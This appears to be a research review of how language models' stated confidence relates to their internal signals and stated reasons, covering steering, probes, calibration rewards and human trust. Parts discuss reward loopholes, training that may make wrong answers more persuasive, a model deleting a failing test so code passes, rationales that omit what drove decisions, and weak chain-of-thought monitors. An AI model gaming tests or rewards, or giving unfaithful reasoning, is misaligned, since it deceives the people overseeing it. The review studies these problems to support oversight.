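| Added at the paragraph break | Where the next paragraph was ordinary | Where the next paragraph began with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting an ordinary step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

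The edits had the intended effects, and the random vectors didn't reproduce them. But the edit for doubt explicitly predicted the sentence "Wait, let me double-check that." It may have made that wording more likely without making the model less sure of its answer, much as the commitment direction did. Vitenko measured expressions of doubt but not stated confidence, so we can't tell whether stated confidence would have changed too.

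The same study shows that the angle between two directions can be misleading. Averaging the edits for an ordinary step over 35 places in one trace gave a direction that removed about 90% of doubtful paragraphs. Even a small push the opposite way raised their number from about 29 to 53 per answer. But the average of the edits for doubt, made at the same 35 places, had no reliable effect. The two kinds of edit had opposite meanings, yet their average directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.022. Vitenko suggests that the 35 places, all just before an expression of doubt, may already have contained most of what the edit for doubt would add.

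Doubt was also only loosely related to correctness. In 1,000 other traces, the model already had the right answer before 43% of its doubtful paragraphs, and checking left that answer unchanged in 97% of those cases. Vitenko built one direction from episodes of doubt that fixed a wrong answer and another from episodes that left a right answer unchanged, and the two were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99. But a separate probe predicted whether a useful check was about to begin, with an AUROC of 0.84, so the activations contained information about which checks would help that the doubt direction didn't capture. Leaving alone the checks that the probe predicted would be useful didn't improve accuracy compared with leaving the same share of places alone at random.

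### One direction for several kinds of confidence

Other evidence favours a shared signal. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model is on course to achieve its goal. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The *value axis* is the average activation after the text satisfies the rule minus the average before, measured in the first paragraph after the player has discovered the rule.

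The value axis came from a word game, but it also affected the model's behaviour on maths and programming problems. Jiang and colleagues gave the model 400 unfinished solutions to competition maths problems and asked whether each would reach the correct answer. Steering up the axis produced more "yes" answers, and steering down produced fewer. The effect reversed when they asked whether the answer would be incorrect, so the axis doesn't just promote the word "yes". Steering up also made the model backtrack less when it wrote its own solutions, and made its programs shorter, with fewer comments.

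Steering changed the model's assessment of the unfinished solutions without changing the visible reasons in them. An internal state can therefore shift reported confidence directly, although the reasons may normally help set that state. Jiang and colleagues measured a yes-or-no judgement, not a written percentage.

The value axis also responds to things unrelated to whether an answer is right. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value among the options rose from 21% before training to 36% after. They then told 20 of these models to use their preferred word when naming variables in a program. The models wrote fewer comments, as they had when steered up the axis. Telling them to use other words had little effect.

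If stated confidence depends on the same signal, renaming a variable might make a model more confident in an otherwise unchanged solution. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same program with different variable names and asking the model for its confidence as a percentage each time.

### Do the results conflict?

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The value axis shifts both reported confidence and backtracking, as does Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction. Only the commitment direction had little effect on the rating, and it mainly affects the next word. One broad signal could therefore influence both confidence and doubt, while narrower signals influence only whether the model writes "Wait". That would also fit Mazzaccara and colleagues' finding that features for words of doubt had almost no effect on numerical ratings.

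The value axis doesn't contradict the separation of accuracy and stated confidence either. On maths problems, Jiang and colleagues compared the axis with the model's own assessment of its answer. That assessment can share a signal with backtracking even if neither predicts correctness well. They did compare correct programs with corrupted ones, and the correct version usually scored higher on the axis. The difference was clearest when they shuffled the lines or shortened variable names to single letters, and smaller for realistic bugs. Shortening the names doesn't make a program wrong, so the axis may respond to how well-formed the code looks.

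The methods also differ enough to produce different answers from similar networks:

| Study | Models | Source of the activations | Where the researchers steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, 7–8B | End of the prompt, before any answer | Tokens of the rating |
| Cheng and colleagues | Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and R1 Qwen, 32B | End of the request for confidence, or end of a proposed answer | One token |
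| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | Paragraph breaks just before doubt | One paragraph break, or many |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Many tokens before and after a success | Every token |

Three of the four studies include a Qwen3 model, so the model family is unlikely to explain the differences by itself. The choice of groups to compare when finding a direction probably matters more. In the data for the commitment direction, a backtracking word followed more than half of the earlier proposals but no more than about 2% of the final ones, so the direction was bound to capture whether such a word came next. Steering every token also gives a direction more chances to affect several kinds of behaviour than steering a single token.

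An experimenter could settle much of this by extracting all the directions from one model at the same token, steering along each with equal strength, and measuring the rating, backtracking and accuracy each time. Steering along random directions as well would show how much any steering of that strength changes the results.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

If stated confidence follows a broad signal that isn't correctness, that signal could be the readiness to stand by an answer that Kumaran's probes suggested. The experiment behind those probes had three steps. The model first answered a question. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. Finally, it saw them again and chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The request for a rating didn't mention this later choice. The measure of interest is

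decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence is a better guide to what the model will do than to whether it is right.

Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The gap was between 0.05 and 0.26 for ratings on a ten-step scale and usually close to zero for answer probability. The pattern across models remained when a more neutral prompt replaced the one encouraging caution, although GPT-4o then withheld its answer on 35% of factual questions, down from 72%.

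A positive gap doesn't by itself show that the rating measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will rate "Sydney" highly and show it to the user. The rating predicts the decision to show the answer but not whether the answer is correct, yet it is still the model's estimate of correctness.

To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and should predict neither. But in that account the model withholds its answer when the estimate is too low, so an error that lowers the estimate also makes withholding more likely. The leftover errors would then predict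 the decision without predicting correctness. The result fits a separate readiness to commit, but it fits a mistaken estimate that affects both the rating and the decision about as well.

The activations gave a similar result. In Gemma 4 31B, the direction that predicted the decision from the post-answer token was nearly orthogonal to the one that predicted correctness (cosine −0.01). But the correctness probe was weak, so its direction may be too uncertain for this cosine to be informative.

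Steering provides better evidence. Kumaran extracted one direction from answers with high and low ratings and another from answers with high and low answer probability. In the layers that best predicted the decision, their cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48. Kumaran then removed from each direction the component it shared with the other:

v_separate = v − (v · û) · û

Here v is one direction and û is the other, scaled to length 1. Steering towards low confidence along the separated rating direction made the model withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withheld only about 15% of its answers. Steering along the separated answer-probability direction also changed whether the model withheld answers. So the decision to withhold an answer can depend on something specific to stated confidence, although removing answer probability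 doesn't necessarily remove every estimate of correctness.

Kumaran didn't attempt the separated steering in Gemma 3 27B because the two directions had a cosine of about 0.80 in the relevant layers, so little would have remained to distinguish them. Two models from the same family can therefore differ a lot in how much these signals overlap, even with the same method at the same token.

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. The models had access to their reasoning traces both when they rated their answers and when they decided whether to show those answers. A persuasive but mistaken trace could therefore raise the rating and make the model more likely to show the answer, producing a gap even if the rating and the decision both depended entirely on the stated reasons. Removing the trace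 from only one of the two steps would help show how much of the agreement between them comes from reading the same argument.

One model, Qwen 3 235B, was tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.54 on factual questions and 0.70 on science and maths questions. Without reasoning, the figures were 0.56 and 0.65. The model's answers could differ between the two modes, so even the gain on science and maths doesn't show that the ratings came from the reasoning.

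## Score and train the match between reasons and confidence

Probing and steering need access to a model's activations. Most readers have only a single reply, but they can check whether its stated confidence fits its reasons. A program could score this fit in each reply and flag suspicious ones, and developers could train models to raise the score. Such training might teach a model to lower its confidence when its argument is weak, but the model could also raise its score by writing more convincing arguments without changing its confidence.

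### Marking the argument

CoRA, the training method of Xiong and colleagues, builds on their comparison between a judge model's score for an argument, Q, and the answer probability, C. The judge reads the question, the options, some background facts, the argument and the chosen option, but not the correct answer. It marks six general points, such as whether the argument uses relevant evidence and whether it leads to the chosen option, and two points specific to the subject, such as whether the arithmetic is right. The marks combine into a score from 0 to 1:

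Q = 0.75 · Q_general + 0.25 · Q_subject − P

P is a penalty for serious failures. The *alignment error* is the average gap between Q and C:

E = (1/N) · Σ |C_i − Q_i|

During training, the model writes eight replies to each question, and the training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The reward R depends on an alignment score T, which can't go below 0 or above 1:

T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 · max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 · max(Q − C, 0)

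R = A · (1 + 0.2T) − 0.2 · (1 − A) · C − 0.1 · max(C − Q, 0)

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 and the judge scores its argument 0.50. The gap is 0.45, so T = 0.30 + 0.38 − 0.27 = 0.41. If the answer is correct, the reward is 1 + 0.082 − 0.045 = 1.037. If it is wrong, the reward is −0.19 − 0.045 = −0.235.

The model can close this gap by changing either its confidence or its argument. If the answer is right, lowering its confidence to 0.50 raises the reward to 1.10, but improving the argument to 0.95 raises it to 1.19. If the answer is wrong, lowering its confidence raises the reward more, to −0.10, but a more convincing argument for the wrong answer still raises it a little, to −0.19. These differences are small compared with the reward for being right, but when all eight replies are wrong, they are the only training signal.

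### Did confidence move, or the argument?

Xiong and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three sets and tested them on 500 others. MathQA contains maths word problems, MedQA medical exam questions and OpenBookQA elementary science questions. The table gives the alignment error in percentage points, as measured by a judge not used in the training. "Correctness only" is the same kind of training with a reward only for right answers.

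| Questions and model | Error: untrained | Error: correctness only | Error: CoRA | Accuracy: correctness only → CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA, Ministral | 4.56 | 4.55 | 1.65 | 79.8% → 80.2% |
| MathQA, Qwen | 14.35 | 10.28 | 9.53 | 77.2% → 76.4% |
| MathQA, Gemma | 16.70 | 15.73 | 11.28 | 61.8% → 63.4% |
| MedQA, Ministral | 6.09 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 66.8% → 64.6% |
| MedQA, Qwen | 26.20 | 22.31 | 20.29 | 54.4% → 52.0% |
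| MedQA, Gemma | 18.31 | 16.91 | 6.02 | 54.6% → 55.6% |
| OpenBookQA, Ministral | 5.28 | 4.59 | 3.66 | 86.4% → 87.4% |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 10.44 | 9.46 | 5.65 | 82.6% → 86.0% |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 9.02 | 7.59 | 7.29 | 84.2% → 84.0% |

Xiong and colleagues report that CoRA reduces error by up to 26.51%, which matches the difference in average error on MathQA between correctness-only training (10.19) and CoRA (7.49). The reductions for individual models range from 4% to 64%. The medical results also depend on the judge. According to the two other judges, one of which had supplied the scores during training, Ministral and Qwen had lower errors on MedQA after correctness-only training than after CoRA.

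Gemma's large improvement on MedQA came almost entirely from its arguments, whose average score from the judge rose from 81.5% to 94.5%. Its average confidence fell only from 98.7% to 97.8%, calculated as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model was overconfident at every level. After training, 44% of its answers were still wrong. The arguments for those answers must have averaged at least 88%, even if every argument for a right answer scored 100%. The same calculation gives at least 62% for the untrained model. These are only lower bounds, but they fit the worry that the training made wrong answers more persuasive.

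When confidence is always close to 100%, the alignment error is close to the number of points the argument lost. Gemma's arguments fell 5.5 points short of full marks on average, and its alignment error was 6.0. Confidence is probably so high because CoRA uses answer probability, which implicit answer conditioning inflates. A simple check would be to pair each reply's confidence with the judge's score for a different reply. If the average gap between the two hardly grows, the alignment error isn't measuring whether individual arguments and confidences match.

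The two scales don't obviously correspond either. A score of 0.50 means an argument earned half the marks, not that its conclusion has a 50% chance of being true.

Some evidence suggests that CoRA made the reasoning itself more informative. Xiong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct, using surface features of the argument such as its length and the number of hedging words. For Qwen on MathQA, the classifier's AUROC was 0.592 after correctness-only training and 0.741 after CoRA. But for Gemma on MedQA, where the alignment error fell most, it was only 0.554 after CoRA.

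None of this tests whether confidence depends on the stated reasons, because Xiong and colleagues didn't alter the trained models' arguments to see whether confidence changed accordingly. They acknowledge that an argument can satisfy the judge without reflecting how the model decided. To test the number users see, an experiment would also have to measure stated confidence instead of answer probability.

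### Scoring words of doubt

An older kind of score needs no verdict on the argument's quality. Yona and colleagues turn their comparison of a model's wording with its consistency across samples into a score. For a reply that makes a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim after seeing only the reply. A claim stated without hedging has a decisiveness of 1, so if the model's confidence in it is 0.75, its faithfulness is 0.75.

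A model that is nearly always consistent could score well on this measure just by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore average the score over ten levels of confidence, weighting each equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models they tested scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking the models to hedge where appropriate raised some scores, to 0.70 at best, but the hedges were only weakly related to consistency.

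In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) extend the score to every step of a reasoning trace. They measure internal confidence in three ways. The first uses token probabilities alone, and the second combines them with activations. For the third, they keep the trace up to a given step, sample ten continuations, and count how many agree with what the model originally wrote next.

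For the same set of whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the confidence measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with the one based on sampling. Whether a model's hedges appear to reflect its confidence can therefore depend on which measure a researcher uses.

The overall scores for the two main reasoning models, between 0.65 and 0.79, aren't comparable with the lower scores from 2024, because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model uses. A model whose internal confidence always lay between 0.6 and 0.8 would score at least 0.9 by writing every step in the same mildly confident tone.

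Their comparison of models before and after training on reasoning traces is more informative. On graduate-level questions, a Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its internal confidence, as measured from activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The training made the model sound more hesitant but did not make it less confident by that measure. Some of this mismatch may be harmless, because a step such as "maybe try factoring" expresses doubt about the method, not the answer. Prompts that had improved the match in ordinary models barely improved it in reasoning models.

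These scores assess the wording of the reasons, not the percentage a model states. They also compare existing signals without changing the reasons, so a good score could arise because the signals share a common cause.

### Checking confidence against itself

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, leave the reasons out and test whether a model's confidences obey the rules of probability. Confidence in competing answers to a question should add up to 1. Confidence in the answer to a two-part question should equal the product

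confidence in the first part × confidence in the second part, given the first

A model's confidence in its answer to a two-part question also shouldn't exceed its confidence in the second part when the prompt supplies the answer to the first, since the model then has less to work out.

The stated confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model badly failed the addition test. The total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, because the model was nearly certain of each of several incompatible answers. It passed the other tests much more easily, but mostly because it rated almost everything close to 100%, and the product rule holds automatically when all three numbers are 1.

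Matta and colleagues also report that the model was less confident on the easier question 31% of the time when confidence was measured by agreement between 16 samples, and 4.9% of the time when the model stated its confidence. With so few samples, some of the reversals in the first measure are probably due to chance.

Other drops in confidence may be rational. Take the question "What is the capital of the country that hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics?" A model that wrongly believes Greece was the host might be 95% confident in Athens. If it is then told that the host was Australia, its confidence might drop to 60% because it is unsure whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney. The second question leaves less to work out, but the drop breaks no rule of probability because the new information corrected a mistaken belief. The test would be fairer on questions where the model already gets the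 first part right.

An experimenter could apply the same idea to stated reasons. If an argument rests on two facts and the answer has no other support, confidence in the answer shouldn't exceed confidence in either fact. The experimenter could ask the model for all three confidence levels separately and look for violations. This would check coherence more strictly than a judge's overall mark, but it still wouldn't test whether the model's confidence depends on its stated reasons.

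### Training a model to explain its uncertainty

Some developers train models to write reasons for their confidence as well as for their answer. An early example, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), sampled 100 responses to each question and grouped similar ones. GPT-4 compared one response from each group and wrote a first-person explanation of what the model seemed unsure about. The confidence label was the share of responses grouped with the correct one, converted to a scale from 1 to 10. The model then learned to write an answer, the explanation and the confidence, in that order.

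In this training data, the explanation and the stated confidence both summarise the same 100 samples. A model could learn to base the confidence on the explanation, or to produce both from an internal assessment, and the two would match in either case. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations improve calibration, but that result is compatible with both possibilities. Swapping the explanations between two replies with the same answer would show whether the confidence depends on the explanation.

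A second stage of training used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − 2 · (A − q)²

where q is the stated confidence. This reward has a loophole. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns the maximum of 1. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right earns only 0.58 on average.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out this problem and remove it by also paying for correctness. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

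R = A − (q − A)²

A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, it maximizes its average score by stating p, which gives an average of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in this way writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46.

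Damani and colleagues then told the trained model to skip the uncertainty analysis. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement. Adding an analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis therefore seems to make some difference, but most of the calibration comes from the reward. The trained model still reasoned before answering, so its stated confidence could depend on that reasoning.

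Damani and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether confidence depends on the stated reasons. For a fixed solution and answer, they had the model write several different analyses, each followed by its own confidence. The confidence usually varied little. They count this consistency as a virtue, and it is one if the analyses raise the same doubts. If some raised serious doubts and others trivial ones, the consistency would suggest that the doubts didn't affect the confidence. Sorting the analyses by how serious their doubts are would help distinguish these cases, and inserting a deliberately alarming analysis would be an even better test.

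In maths, Damani and colleagues found that the analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. ECE nevertheless fell from 0.26 to 0.10, so good calibration evidently didn't require a specific account of what might be wrong. They also tried first training the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, which may mean that better analyses informed the number, but the extra training could have changed much else. (It also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.)

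*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after this kind of training, the stated numbers still cluster on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. A model that uses only a few values can't express small differences between arguments. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduces the clustering by training the model on example confidences before the reinforcement learning.

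*When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to read the question and the whole reply and estimate whether the answer was right. Its estimates had an AUROC 0.161 higher than that of confidence stated after RLCR training. The paper takes this as evidence that a model's activations hold more information than it expresses. But the separate model was a full language model trained on right and wrong answers, so it may have learned to check the answers itself.

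Their method rewards the first model for replies whose correctness the separate model can judge accurately. This makes the written reasoning useful to an outside reader and eliminates stated confidence. But the separate model might rely only on the question and answer. Testing it without the written reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributes to its judgments.

### Training the number can change the reasoning

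Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained two small models only on confidence. For each school maths problem, a model made ten attempts, and the label was the share that succeeded, from 0 to 100. The training corrected only the tokens that stated the confidence:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, q), summed over the confidence tokens

Here q is the question and y_t is the token at position t. Nothing in this formula rewards a better or longer solution.

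The solutions changed anyway. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from checking its own work in less than 1.5% of its replies to checking it in 20%, mostly when its confidence was low. Its average reply grew from 227 to 289 tokens, its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81.

As a control, Jang and colleagues trained on random labels, and replies were 49 tokens shorter than with correct labels. Most of the lengthening therefore came from the information about difficulty in the correct labels, not from fine-tuning in general. ECE depended much less on whether the labels were correct, falling from 0.207 to 0.057 with correct labels and to about 0.11 with random ones.

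Confidence influences reasoning here, but through training. The model states its number after the solution, so the number can't have caused the checking in the same reply. More likely, learning to predict success strengthened an internal assessment that also affects how the model solves problems. In Cheng and colleagues' steering results, a low-confidence state made backtracking more likely, which shows that such a link is possible.

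To test whether a model's confidence relies on its visible reasoning, Jang and colleagues asked for its confidence both before and after it reasoned. The two calibration curves were broadly similar, and they conclude that the model doesn't depend heavily on seeing its reasoning. The comparison can't show this, because an ideal model would be calibrated at both points even if its reasoning changed its confidence on individual questions. They would need to compare the model's confidence before and after reasoning on each question.

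Their conclusion may still be right, because the training encourages it. Every attempt at a question gets the same label, whether sound or hopeless, so the model can best predict the label by judging the question and ignoring the quality of the solution. Finlay and colleagues avoid this by using the success rate only for the confidence stated before reasoning.

### Rewarding dependence itself

The table compares what each method teaches the model to match with the nearest thing to a test of dependence after training.

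| Method | What confidence should match | Nearest test of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| CoRA | The judge's score for the argument, and correctness | None |
| SaySelf | Agreement between samples, then correctness | Whether explanations improve calibration |
| RLCR | Correctness of this answer | Skipping or rewriting the uncertainty analysis |
| Confidence labels alone | Success rate on the question | Asking before and after reasoning |

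A model can meet any of these targets without basing its stated confidence on its reasons. Yang and colleagues found that calibration training sometimes made confidence less sensitive to flaws in the reasoning, which suggests that this is a real risk. But Seo and colleagues did make confidence depend on the answer, using training that contrasted right answers with wrong ones.

The same approach could work for reasons. The training would pair a sound argument with a flawed one for the same answer, and penalise the model unless its confidence was lower after the flawed one:

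L = max(0, m − (μ_sound − μ_flawed))

Here μ is expected confidence and m is the smallest acceptable difference. As in other tests with planted errors, the model would have to be unable to answer the questions without the working. The model might also learn to recognise the style of whoever planted the flaws, so after training the experimenter should test it on harmless paraphrases and on mistakes from its own traces.

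## What a mismatch means for people who oversee models

The value of training a model to base its stated confidence on its reasons depends on how people use that confidence. A reader may use it to decide whether to trust an answer, a company may use it to choose which answers a person should check, and a reviewer may compare it with the reasoning trace to look for signs of trouble.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

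If a flaw is twice as common with wrong answers as with right ones, a reader who spots it should halve the odds that the answer is right, as in the Canberra example. That would lower a model's stated confidence of 80% to 67%. But if the model had already lowered its confidence because of the flaw, halving the odds would count the flaw twice. A reader therefore can't properly combine the stated reasons and confidence without knowing whether the confidence depends on the reasons. If the stated confidence is well calibrated, though, even a reader who can't follow the argument knows roughly how often such answers are right.

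Readers who have only the explanation are poor at judging whether an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own answer probability or P(True), which the readers didn't see. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

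In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, the readers' calibration and AUROC improved. They selected these cases with a rule outside the model, so the benefit didn't require the model to base its confidence on its reasons. But on multiple-choice questions, the readers' own answers didn't become more accurate. Readers could recognise a doubtful answer, but they probably didn't know enough to replace it.

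Explanations seem to help more when readers can check them. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people got 72.5% right with a model's explanations, 48.5% with only its prediction and 47.0% with predicted probabilities. An LSAT reader can check most of an argument on the page. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, instead used maths and science problems that were too hard for most of their participants:

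| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In these figures, the trace increased acceptance of right answers only, although Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Showing both sides looks promising, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

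Readers also miss some kinds of flaws more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked if it contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, but in only 39% of cases where it skipped an important step (and in 16% of cases with no planted error). Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40%, but barely changed how much people agreed with the model or trusted it. If a model sounds confident whatever the quality of its argument, its tone doesn't help readers find flaws and makes them less likely to check for them.

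When people see a model's reasons and confidence score together, the two can favor different answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched expert trivia teams work with pairs of AI systems. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system used the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Anyone who compared only the numbers would have chosen carbon. Across the tournament, decisions that followed confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, but teams rarely decided that way. Teams switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited clues from the question. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so easier questions could account for some of this difference.

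Practice doesn't solve the problem unless people find out which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. With feedback after each question, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

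### Sending low-confidence answers to a person

A system that sends doubtful answers to a person needs confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right, and a company can check 300 answers from each. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% on 700 answers, of which 630 are right, and 23.3% on the other 300, of which 70 are right. Both models have an ECE of about zero.

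| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 300 at random | The 300 rated 23.3% |
| Errors caught | About 90 | 230 |
| Accuracy once the checker corrects them | 79% | 93% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The system would still catch 230 errors if Model B's confidence didn't depend on its reasons, for example if it gave 90% for every history question and 23.3% for every tax question. So a mismatch between confidence and reasons doesn't make the system worse at catching errors, as long as the questions and the model's accuracy on them stay the same.

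Suppose a fault in the search tool gives the model the wrong documents, and its accuracy on history questions falls from 90% to 60%. The 700 answers now contain 280 errors instead of 70, but the model still rates every answer at 90%, so none goes to a person for review. If the model's confidence depended on its reasons, that confidence might fall when the documents didn't support the argument. If it doesn't depend on them, the company can look for such faults by checking a random sample of high-confidence answers. In a sample of 50, the checker would expect about 5 errors before the fault and 20 after it.

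Some systems leave this decision to the model by letting it decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines what makes a model decline. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. Its answer probability on that run predicted whether it would decline on a second run far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. When answer probability was 10 points higher, the chance of declining was about 12 points lower.

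The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. The model declined 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but because it answered many more, wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%.

This evidence that confidence controls declining is slightly confounded, because the steering direction includes the model's inclination to decline as well as its confidence in the answer. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with questions where the preference was weak. The GPT-4o results avoid this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before declining was an option, but those results show only a correlation. Kumaran later steered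 along a direction taken from confidence ratings, and the results support the causal claim.

The models in these experiments wrote no explanations, so we don't know whether they would have mentioned confidence if they had. But an internal signal can evidently affect whether a user gets an answer, even when the signal doesn't appear in the text. Someone who reads only the stated reasons could miss why a model answered one question and declined another.

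A company also shouldn't assume that a model will apply a confidence threshold as instructed. The researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a given percentage. With the threshold set at 46%, it still declined about half the time when its answer probability was 80%. It is safer to have the model write its confidence and let ordinary software apply the threshold.

### Reading traces for signs of trouble

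Stated confidence is a poor way to choose which traces a reviewer should read for misconduct, because it is about whether the answer is correct. A model that deletes a failing test to make a program pass may be 95% confident that the program will pass. Stated confidence would have this limit even if the stated reasons fully determined it.

The reviewer also needs the trace to include what affected the decision. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested this with GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to decide whether to look at safety evidence before deploying a system, such as a fraud detector. Looking could lose the model points, and a failure after deployment lost it more. Tafveez took cases where a model had chosen not to look, changed one feature of the scenario, and recorded whether the decision changed and whether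 the new rationale mentioned the feature.

| Change to the scenario | Decision changed | Rationale mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| A named report may exist, instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Chance of a problem rises to 70% (Sonnet 4.6) | 30% | 92–97% |

The rationales gave a good account of cost but often left out how the scenario described the evidence. They usually mentioned probability, which had much less effect on most of the models, though Opus 4.8 changed its decision in 66% of cases. Tafveez chose cases where each change could plausibly matter, so the percentages don't apply to decisions in general.

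Omissions from a model's stated reasons are more worrying than mentions of factors that didn't change its decision. If a model writes that even a 70% chance of a problem doesn't justify looking, it has mentioned probability accurately, although probability didn't change the decision. The test of the named report is imperfect, though, because Tafveez also had to reword the sentences about probability and severity to fit it.

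Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar gap in simpler decisions. Models chose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the named one only 61.0% of the time. Part of the gap comes from wrong predictions, where the statistical model identifies an attribute that favours the wrong option, while the language model normally names one that favours its actual choice. Without those cases, the match rate would be about 76%.

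Even a trace that reflects the real reasons is useful only if the reviewer can judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a panel of three language models grade analyses of security flaws in code. They gave the panel the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The panel unanimously accepted one model's claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. That can't happen, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

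In another test by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified in all 22 cases whether a misleading hint had changed an answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the trace helped.

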